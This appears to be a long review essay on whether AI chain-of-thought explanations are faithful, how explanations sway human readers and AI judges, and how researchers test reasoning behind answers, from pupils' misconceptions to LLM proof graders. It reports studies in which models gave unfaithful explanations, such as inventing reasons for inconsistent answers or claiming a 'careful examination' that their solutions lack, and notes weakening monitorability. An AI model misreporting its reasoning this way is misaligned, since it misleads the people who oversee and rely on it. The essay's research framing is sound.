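Hints and deletions are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful explanations in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

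When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no. Its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, which is correct and implies that the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

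Arcuschin and colleagues made 4,834 pairs of questions and had 15 leading models answer each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across all similar questions, and the question it usually got wrong was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
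|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short chain of thought | 0.04% |

Reasoning models generally did better, but more reasoning did not always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 1,024, its rate rose slightly. It had often said under the lower limit that it lacked the information to answer, but under the higher limit it sometimes kept reasoning until it invented a reason for yes or no.

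Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models leaned towards one answer and then found arguments for it. But changing the order of the names may instead have led a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for one film, and to base each answer on the facts it stated. This could explain many of the unfaithful pairs, since in the typical model about half of them involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. It can't explain the 18% in which only the argument changed. The team also found signs of a leaning towards one answer inside models before they had written any reasoning.

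The lowest rates are hard to interpret, because the team estimates that about 2% of its pairs, or nearly 100, are still ambiguous, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on only two. A model can also pass this test with unfaithful explanations, as long as they don't contradict each other. If it copied both answers from a reliable source and wrote a good argument for each, asking the question both ways round would not expose this.

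The same team looked for hidden shortcuts in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The answer is only n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, but its solution contains no such examination. A proof would show that a, b and c must all be multiples of 3 when n is 2, and all even when n is larger. Dividing them by 3 or by 2 would then give a smaller solution, and this could be repeated forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers.

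Arcuschin and colleagues call such steps unfaithful because the model doesn't acknowledge them in the solution, and because the strongest models classified the same steps as illogical in a separate conversation. The second reason is weak, since people often spot a mistake on rereading that they missed while writing, and their first attempt was then unsound but not dishonest. The model's claim to have done a careful examination is better evidence, because the solution doesn't contain one.

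### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation gives the real reason for an answer, it should help a reader predict the same solver's answers to related questions. A pupil who says that 371 + 249 is even because both numbers have three digits should also say that 371 + 248 is even. If the pupil says the second sum is odd, the rule about digits probably didn't produce the first answer. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a group of studies that test language models in this way. A reader sees the model's explanation and predicts its answer to a changed question, and the researchers compare the prediction with the model's actual answer.

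Readers' predictions of a model's answers have to improve because of the explanation. If the model answers 90% of the related questions correctly, a reader who works out the correct answers will predict 90% of its answers without reading its explanations. Researchers therefore need a second group who see the questions but not the explanations. Nisbett and Wilson used similar reasoning when they compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses, as did Morris and colleagues.

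An explanation can also support good predictions without being faithful. Suppose a model copies its answers from a user's guesses, which have always been right so far, and explains them with a sound textbook argument. Readers could use that argument to predict every answer until the user guessed wrong. To expose the copying, a researcher would have to suspect it already and include a wrong guess in the changed questions. Zaman and Srivastava point out that an explanation can let readers reproduce the model's answer and still leave out the hint.

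### Mumbling or reasoning?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this evidence on chains of thought. In the Quanta essay, Melanie Mitchell says that writing a chain of thought makes models more accurate, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to the model's internal process and much of it can be removed.

Kambhampati goes further and compares a model's chain of thought to mumbling. People mumble to jog their memory, and the words hardly matter if the right thing comes to mind. He suggests that a model does something between matching patterns and reasoning, and that the text makes a good continuation more likely. If so, it is a mistake to read the text as a record of anything. In a paper presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, his group urged researchers to stop calling the text "thinking".

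Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the sceptical research. He says that OpenAI's models reason as a human would, and points to the model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May 2026. A 2025 paper by Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed completely on surprisingly simple tasks. Bubeck says those failures reflected a quirk of training that is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models.

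Bubeck may be right about that, but it doesn't settle the question of faithfulness, because the Apple paper was about whether models get correct answers. A model could solve every task and still write explanations that leave out what it relied on. The geometry proof doesn't settle the question either. Bubeck says OpenAI has published the chain of thought behind it, but the company released a summary, which two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Readers can use the summary to check whether the argument works, but not how closely it follows what the model did.

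Kambhampati's hypothesis also goes beyond the evidence. The experiments with dots and irrelevant text show that the words don't always matter. But Lanham and colleagues found that models sometimes relied heavily on what they had written, which would be hard to explain if the words never mattered.

How much the dispute matters depends on what a reader wants from the text. Someone checking a proof needs only a sound argument, but someone predicting whether the model will handle the next case in the same way needs a faithful explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for finding bad reasoning than for certifying good reasoning. This seems right, because an invalid step shows that the argument fails however the model reached its answer, while a flawless argument may not be the one the model used.

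Much of the evidence comes from small or old models. Richards and colleagues tested only small ones, and so did Zaman and Srivastava in their main experiments, though they report similar results for larger models. The study with dots is from 2024, and the models in Anthropic's hint tests and in the paired-question tests date from early 2025 or before. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the tests to 12 reasoning models with published parameters, some very large, and notes that earlier studies mostly covered companies' private models or a single open family. Outsiders can't run all of these tests on the newest private models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish those models' raw chains of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release and reports that several of the properties people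 rely on to monitor AI systems are getting weaker.

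## What AI explanations do to their readers' judgement

Most readers of an AI system's explanation can't test whether it is faithful, and they want to know whether to accept the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore lists utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people do what they are trying to do.

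For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, a useful explanation leads to accepting more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Making every answer look better is not enough. Suppose readers see 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Right judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
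| Explanation A | 75 | 65 | 10 | 110 |
| Explanation B | 70 | 40 | 30 | 130 |

With explanation A, readers accept 15 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones, so they are right as often as before. With explanation B, they accept no more answers in total than without an explanation, but a larger share of those they accept are correct. The percentage of correct answers readers accept, minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept, measures how well they tell the two apart. The result is 0 for someone who guesses and 100 for someone who is never wrong.

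Explanation A would look better if the AI were usually right. If 180 of the 200 answers were correct and readers accepted the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before, the explanation would raise their correct judgements from 118 to 142. But it would also lead them to accept 13 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10, and simply telling readers that the system is usually right might improve their judgements as much.

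### Exam answers that readers couldn't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared five ways of presenting an answer. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each format, and showed each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four wrongly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

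One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it by a different model. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was correct, which another model had written afterwards. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The team's main measure was false trust, the share of the answers a reader accepts that are actually wrong:

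false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
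| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column uses the figures in the paper's appendix, because some of those in its main text don't match the other columns.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. They say that only arguments both for and against an answer made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

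Their numbers don't really support this. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, and people who saw no explanation accepted 54.2%. The chain of thought raised acceptance only for correct answers, by about 15 points. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but by only 4 points for wrong answers. With the summary, as with the arguments for and against, people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

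The paper also says that explanations significantly increased false trust, yet false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The team suggests that people with limited knowledge couldn't judge an answer on its own. That is probably right, but it implies that the explanations helped.

The statistical tests are inconclusive. They compare every other format with the one that argues both sides, but never compare the chain of thought with no explanation. Of 12 tests on people's judgements, two were significant. People were more accurate with both sides than with no explanation, and they accepted fewer wrong answers with both sides than with the one-sided argument. With 12 tests, one significant result could easily be chance. In a simpler comparison in the paper, people were 7.3 points more accurate with both sides than with no explanation, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

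Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the chain of thought's true effect on how often people accept wrong answers could be anywhere from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 14 points. The range is actually somewhat wider, because each person judged several answers. Chains of thought may well mislead people, but this study doesn't show that they do.

If we take the percentages at face value, the full chain of thought and the two-sided arguments helped equally. Compared with readers of the two-sided arguments, readers of the chain of thought accepted about seven more of every 100 correct answers and about seven more of every 100 wrong ones. The two-sided arguments would therefore be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, readers would judge 72 of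 every 100 answers correctly with the chain of thought and 66 with the two-sided arguments, compared with 90 if they accepted every answer.

It isn't obvious why arguments against an answer would help, since the model had to produce some even when the answer was correct. For one correct answer about an integral, it gave the objections that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that someone could get a sign wrong, though nobody had made either mistake. Perhaps objections like these led people to read the arguments for the answer more carefully, but the study didn't test this.

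### Helpful to whom?

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, but for only 56.5% of the full chains of thought. The one-sided arguments came from a different model, which had been given only the question and the answer, so they couldn't have been based on R1's reasoning. People seem to have been rating how plausible the text was, and a tidy argument reads better than a long chain of thought that repeatedly backtracks.

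When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Helpful explanations may not have caused the lower accuracy, because people rated helpfulness after giving their verdict. Like the mock jurors, they may have rated the reasoning more highly because they had already accepted its conclusion.

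Prior knowledge also made a difference. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, but only 61.5% of the time with arguments for and against. People who said they couldn't solve the problem did worse than chance with no explanation, at 46.7%, and best with the full chain of thought, at 58.9%. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that an explanation would help more when someone has no other way to judge the answer.

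### Sources and contradictions

The worry that explanations make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones is older than chains of thought. Palod and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Si and colleagues (2024) reported something similar for people checking facts with a language model, but with only 16 people per condition. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy.

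Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight obscure factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The team varied whether Theta explained its answers and whether it linked to sources.

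| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was correct | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because the team picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound right. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by nearly 5. The rise for wrong answers is small enough that, taken alone, it could be due to chance.

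Sources shown without an explanation did better. They raised readers' agreement with correct answers and cut their agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation reversed most of that cut.

People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't look. Careful people may have been more likely to open a source, which could explain the difference.

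The sources in this experiment were all real and tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, especially if so few people open them.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

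The team hadn't planned these contradictions, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference. Seven in ten people still went along with an explanation that refuted its own answer. When a model reasons coherently from one false premise, its explanation has no contradiction for readers to notice.

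### Evidence on the same page

People may ignore sources because opening a link and reading a web page takes effort. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence one click away on the same screen. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI system's verdict on each, its stated certainty, and two documents on which it had based the verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

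One group also read an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The explanation quoted evidence from a document that a windmill on a good site could generate that much in three years or less. A second group read why the system was more or less certain, including which passages conflicted. A third group saw only the verdict and how certain the system was.

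| Shown with the verdict | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to quoted evidence make it easier to notice when the evidence doesn't support the verdict, and some participants reported finding errors this way. But the explanations didn't make people measurably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

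The documents may have mattered more than the explanations. People said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen, and only three people never opened a document. But every group had the documents, so we can't tell how people would have done without them.

People also seem to have read less of the evidence when they were given an explanation. Warren and colleagues report that people without an explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations). This did no visible harm in the study, but it could if an explanation quoted its evidence selectively, a risk they raise particularly for long documents.

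### AI judges of images and text

Developers often have language models judge other models' answers, including the explanations that come with them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations sway these judges too, using 14 models that can process images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. In one example, the image was a chart of several countries' GDP per person over time, and the question was which country ended up second lowest.

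The study used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them. The team kept the image and the answer the same and changed only the accompanying text.

| Text shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 |
| Plain explanation, written afterwards | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 |
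| Chain of thought, written with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 |
| Vacuous explanation | 74.9% | 54.5% | 20.4 |
| Explanation from a different question | 46.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 |

This is very close to explanation A in the invented example. The first three kinds of explanation made judges accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the judges lowered their threshold for accepting an answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

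The last two rows are controls that test whether judges accept an answer just because some reasoning comes with it. Cai and colleagues wrote a vacuous explanation, which mentions "key visual elements" and "the most salient features" but contains nothing about the question. It made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. An explanation borrowed from a different question of the same type, such as one about Tajikistan's disease burden, made them much less willing. So the judges responded to the content of the text, and text that supported the proposed answer swayed them even when the image contradicted that answer.

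The team tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, compliments and appeals to authority, but on average they worked no better than a plain explanation. This should worry anyone who uses such judges, because a model's explanation can sway them even when the model isn't trying to persuade.

Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. The same judge that had called wrong answers "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted 36% to 39% of them once a plausible explanation was added. It accepted 10% with the vacuous text, which gives an idea of how often a verdict changes for no good reason.

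Explanations swayed some models more than others. The eight with published parameters accepted wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often when they saw a plausible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted them slightly less often, although explanations did sway Luna on a second set of images. Cai and colleagues set each private model's reasoning to the lowest available level, which may have made those judges easier to sway. But when the team asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

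Telling judges to be conservative about accepting an answer helped on average, and so did telling them to work out their own answer first. The first instruction helped Gemma 3-12B a great deal but did not help InternVL3.5-8B. Graders who know the correct answer tend to overlook flaws in reasoning that reaches it, so the second instruction may make judges better at rejecting wrong answers without making them better at judging explanations.

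### When readers could tell the difference

People distinguished correct answers from wrong ones best when they could check them against something other than the explanation. In the fact-checking study, the gap was at least 36 points in every group, including the one with no real explanation. With the exam problems, where people had only the explanation to judge by, it was never more than 21 points. The tasks and choices differed too much for an exact comparison, but Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this pattern, since sources improved people's judgement more than explanations did.

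Sources can help only if they are accurate and people read them, and both Kim's and Warren's results suggest that a good explanation gives people less reason to look at them. A contradiction or a list of objections can also make people more careful. The evidence for each is limited, because contradictions occurred in only three explanations and the test of two-sided arguments had about 25 people per format.

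An explanation that only argues for its answer may still help someone who can follow the argument but couldn't have produced it. In the exam study, such arguments raised acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. With the AI judges, which could have checked the answer against the image, such arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than of correct ones.

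## How researchers test the reasoning behind an answer

Someone reading an AI system's explanation often has only the text to judge it by. A teacher can ask the pupil another question, and education researchers have long used such follow-up questions to find bad reasoning behind correct answers.

### Benny's decimal point

Benny, a twelve-year-old, was making good progress in Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a school programme in which pupils worked through printed exercises alone and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. His teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger (1973) asked Benny to explain his answers and reports the findings in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*.

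Benny solved .7 × .5 by multiplying 7 by 5 and counting the digits after the decimal points. There were two, so he correctly wrote .35. He placed the decimal point the same way for .3 + .4 and wrote .07 instead of .7. Multiplication exercises could not have revealed the problem, because his rule always works for multiplication. Benny also turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers, so 2/10 became 1.2.

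An aide marked Benny's work against an answer key and returned it to him, so his teacher rarely saw his mistakes. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The key listed only one form of each answer, so if it gave 1/2, the aide marked 2/4 wrong. Benny knew that 2/4 was right, and he decided that his other rejected answers were also right, only in a different form.

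Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and tried to correct these ideas, but five weeks later Benny still answered .07. Measuring things made more of an impression on him. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303.0 cm, and he was puzzled that his rule gave 30.30.

One boy's case can't show how common such rules are, and interviews take a lot of time. *A review and comparison of diagnostic instruments to identify students' misconceptions* covers 273 articles on science education published from 1980 to 2014, and interviews were still the most common method, at 53%.

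### Asking for the answer and the reason

Researchers can also use written questions in two parts, where students choose an answer and then a reason for it. In *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching, learning*, Treagust explains how to write them. The writer collects students' mistaken ideas from interviews, open answers and earlier research, and lists them as possible reasons beside the correct one. For example, students say whether magnesium oxide can line the walls of a furnace. It can, because strong forces hold its ions together, but the wrong reasons listed include strong covalent bonds and weak forces between molecules. Students get the mark only if they choose both the right answer and the right reason.

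In *Informing the uninformed*, Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019) gave 81 biomedical students four questions of this kind. One was whether a red blood cell passes through the lungs faster than through the rest of the body. It does, because the same amount of blood flows through both each minute and the lungs hold less blood. Another reason students could choose was that the right side of the heart pumps at a lower pressure than the left. That is true but doesn't explain the difference, so a question like this can identify students who choose a true but irrelevant reason.

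The students averaged 3.07 out of 4 when only the answers counted, and 1.57 when the reasons had to be right too. Part of the drop comes from guessing, because a student who guesses gets about half of yes-or-no answers right but far fewer pairs of answers and reasons. When we average the team's figures corrected for guessing, the scores are about 2.1 and 1.3. On one of the four questions, the two corrected scores are almost the same.

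Students may not choose the reason they actually used. *Two-tier multiple-choice questions for heat and temperature concepts* (Chu et al., 2018) describes a study of a similar test in which none of the students chose the reason they had used. They treated the list of reasons as a separate question and picked whichever one followed from their first answer. The researchers suggested that the test measured test-taking skill more than knowledge.

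### Correct answers about force

Physics teachers often measure their students' understanding of Newton's mechanics with the Force Concept Inventory, a test of 30 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a car pushes a truck at a steady speed, and students compare the car's force on the truck with the truck's force on the car. The forces are equal because two objects always push on each other equally. Some students choose the right answer because they think forces balance when the speed is steady. That reasoning would give the wrong answer if the car sped up, because the forces would still be equal.

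Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, measured how often students answer correctly without correct reasoning. They added short questions, each testing one idea needed to answer an original question, and analysed 1,110 students' responses. They counted a correct answer to an original question as a false positive if the student missed any of its short questions.

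Among students who scored 15 out of 30, between 55% and 62% gave a false positive (a right answer from wrong reasoning) on each of three questions that interviews had already shown to prompt bad reasoning. On a fourth question, with no known problem, 11% did. The four rates add up to 1.85, so on average nearly two of these students' 15 points came from false positives. This estimate could be too high, because students who understand an idea may still get a short question about it wrong, or too low, because students who don't understand it may guess correctly.

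In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues estimate that some students' true scores are less than half their recorded ones. But this figure is much less certain, because they estimated the false positives on 26 of the questions from results on the one question with no known problem.

### Choosing numbers that expose a faulty rule

Flawed reasoning is easier to detect when it leads to a wrong answer. Imran and Bulathwela, who studied the pupil who correctly wrote −3 for (−8) − (−5), found 343 correct answers with flawed reasoning in their data, 71% of them on two of the 15 questions. One was that subtraction. The other was to find A when A/10 = 9/15, where taking 3 from 9 happens to give the correct answer, 6. (They also mention pupils who cross-multiplied mechanically, but that is a valid method even if the pupil doesn't understand it.) Flawed reasoning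 almost never led to a correct answer on 2y = 24, because the usual misunderstandings don't give 12.

They advise question writers to try known errors on the numbers they have chosen, and to change the numbers if an error gives the right answer. In the subtraction (−a) − (−b), the correct answer is b − a. The pupil took the smaller number from the larger and added a minus sign, which is right whenever a is larger than b. Swapping the 8 and the 5 exposes this rule, but it can hide another one:

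| Question | Correct answer | "Subtract, then make it negative" | "Subtract, and two minuses make it positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−8) − (−5) | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| (−5) − (−8) | 3 | −3 | 3 |

Whatever two different numbers the teacher picks, one of these rules will give the right answer, so no single question of this form can expose both. The teacher needs a separate question for each rule.

Imran and Bulathwela also tested whether AI models could spot flawed reasoning in the pupils' written explanations. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 83.6% of the 61 correct answers with flawed reasoning and accepted 94.0% of the correct answers with sound reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B caught about as many of the flawed ones, but it also flagged nearly 45% of the sound ones.

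Even Gemini would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each genuine detection, by the paper's estimate, because correct answers with flawed reasoning are so rare. In 1,000 responses like these, about 600 would be correct with sound reasoning and 16 correct with flawed reasoning. The model would catch about 13 of the 16 and wrongly flag about 36 of the 600, not counting any mistakes on incorrect answers. These false alarms would be a serious problem if the model's verdict went on a pupil's record, but much less of one if a flag only led to a follow-up question, which Imran and Bulathwela suggest may be more practical.

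### Marking the first false step

Researchers often have experts label the steps of a long solution, which first requires deciding what counts as an error. Suppose a solution says that 12 × 15 is 170 and then halves this to get 85. The multiplication is wrong, but the halving is a correct operation on a wrong number, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is a second error. They can avoid this question by marking only the first false step.

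In the physics solutions they studied, Yeadon and colleagues counted a step as an error if it made a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. They did not count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they did count any false claim made along the way. They chose not to identify which error had caused a wrong answer, because that requires a further and less reliable judgement about what each step contributed.

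In a pilot, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. The table shows how often any two of them agreed.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first false one, within one step | 64.3% |
| Which step is the first false one, exactly | 43.4% |

In its discussions, the team disagreed most about passages where a model was trying out ideas. Similarly, in the main study, when the physicists and the separate AI review both identified a false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. Labels for which step is wrong are therefore much less reliable than labels for whether there is an error.

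Agreement was better in Pham and colleagues' study, where annotators judged whether a supplied text supported each step. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 for the type of error. If about 40% of steps were unsupported, 0.82 would mean two annotators agreed on roughly 91% of all steps. Comparing a step with a text is probably easier than checking advanced physics, and a yes-or-no question about each step leaves less room for disagreement than picking one step out of many.

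The first false step may not matter much. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that written proofs often contain a minor slip before the mistake that ruins them. They had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. These labels are more useful than the location of the first false step to someone who wants to know whether the argument works. Yeadon's results support the point, since few of the false steps behind correct answers undermined the argument. But this method requires experts to judge how much each error matters, which Yeadon's team avoided.

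### Checking steps with a program

Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce, so researchers look for ways to automate the labeling. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 programs to generate engineering problems, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. Each program picks realistic numbers and calculates every quantity on the way to the answer. A checker can then look for those quantities in a model's solution and redo any arithmetic the solution shows, which would catch an error such as "80 × 0.2 = 12".

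This reveals differences between models that their final-answer scores don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got almost the same share of final answers right, at 98.7% and 98.8%, but the checker flagged a calculation in 14.3% of Sonnet's correct answers and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Sonnet showed more calculations per solution (5.3 compared with 3.3), but that explains only a small part of the gap. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags on which they gave a verdict.

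The checker misses errors much more often than it flags correct steps. Gull and colleagues also had a language model examine the steps that passed the arithmetic check. In a study with expert labels, the two checks together found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. The team then planted 60 misstated rules in such solutions. The arithmetic check caught none of them, because a solution can state a law of physics wrongly and still contain all the right numbers. Each of four AI judges caught at most about a third.

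Checking a solution against a list of expected quantities can also give good reasoning a low score, because a solver who finds a valid shortcut will skip some of those quantities.

### AI graders of proofs

A proof often has no intermediate numbers to check, so researchers have language models read it as a human marker would. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared six models with human markers on proofs for olympiad problems, which come from hard school competitions. The models had no reference solution, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

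Grading accuracy depended on the prompt as well as the model. Naik and colleagues tried an open-ended prompt, a strict step-by-step prompt, and one with a rubric (a guide to awarding marks). The strict prompt made graders reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

Graders sometimes repeated a proof's bad reasoning and approved it. At other times they filled in a missing argument themselves and passed the proof as if its writer had included it. One prompt made use of this habit by telling the grader to repair the proof and fail it if the repair was substantial. Using several different prompts also helped. When Qwen3.5-35B gave 12 verdicts on each proof and passed it only if at least eight were favourable, its balanced accuracy on one set of proofs rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

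A reference solution may make proofs easier for cheap models to grade. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave graders a correct proof to compare with each of 200 olympiad proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision to pass or fail on 87.5% of them, at a cost of $0.0016 per proof. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5%, at $0.162 per proof. But a grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, because humans had failed most of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7.

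Grayzel also graded 1,000 proofs with three cheap models and passed a proof only if all three did. Human markers had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed under this rule, and the rule rejected 22% of the proofs the humans had passed.

A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues tested this with 888 university-level proofs, chosen partly because an AI grader's verdicts on them varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of the invalid ones. When its explanation also had to match the experts' account of the error, its success rate on the invalid proofs fell to 55.8%. So roughly a fifth of its correct rejections didn't identify the real fault well enough.

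The team's overall score, called balanced F1, combines the rates for valid and invalid proofs:

F1 = 2 × valid rate × invalid rate / (valid rate + invalid rate)

DeepSeek scored 65.1, the best of the 11 graders. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. These rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, but accepting invalid proofs was common across the models.

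Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on supervising AI systems has paid too little attention to whether a judge finds the real error. A judge that rejects a bad proof because of a mistake that isn't there may well accept the next bad proof.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean replaces the grader's opinion with a mechanical test. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms and any assumptions stated in it.

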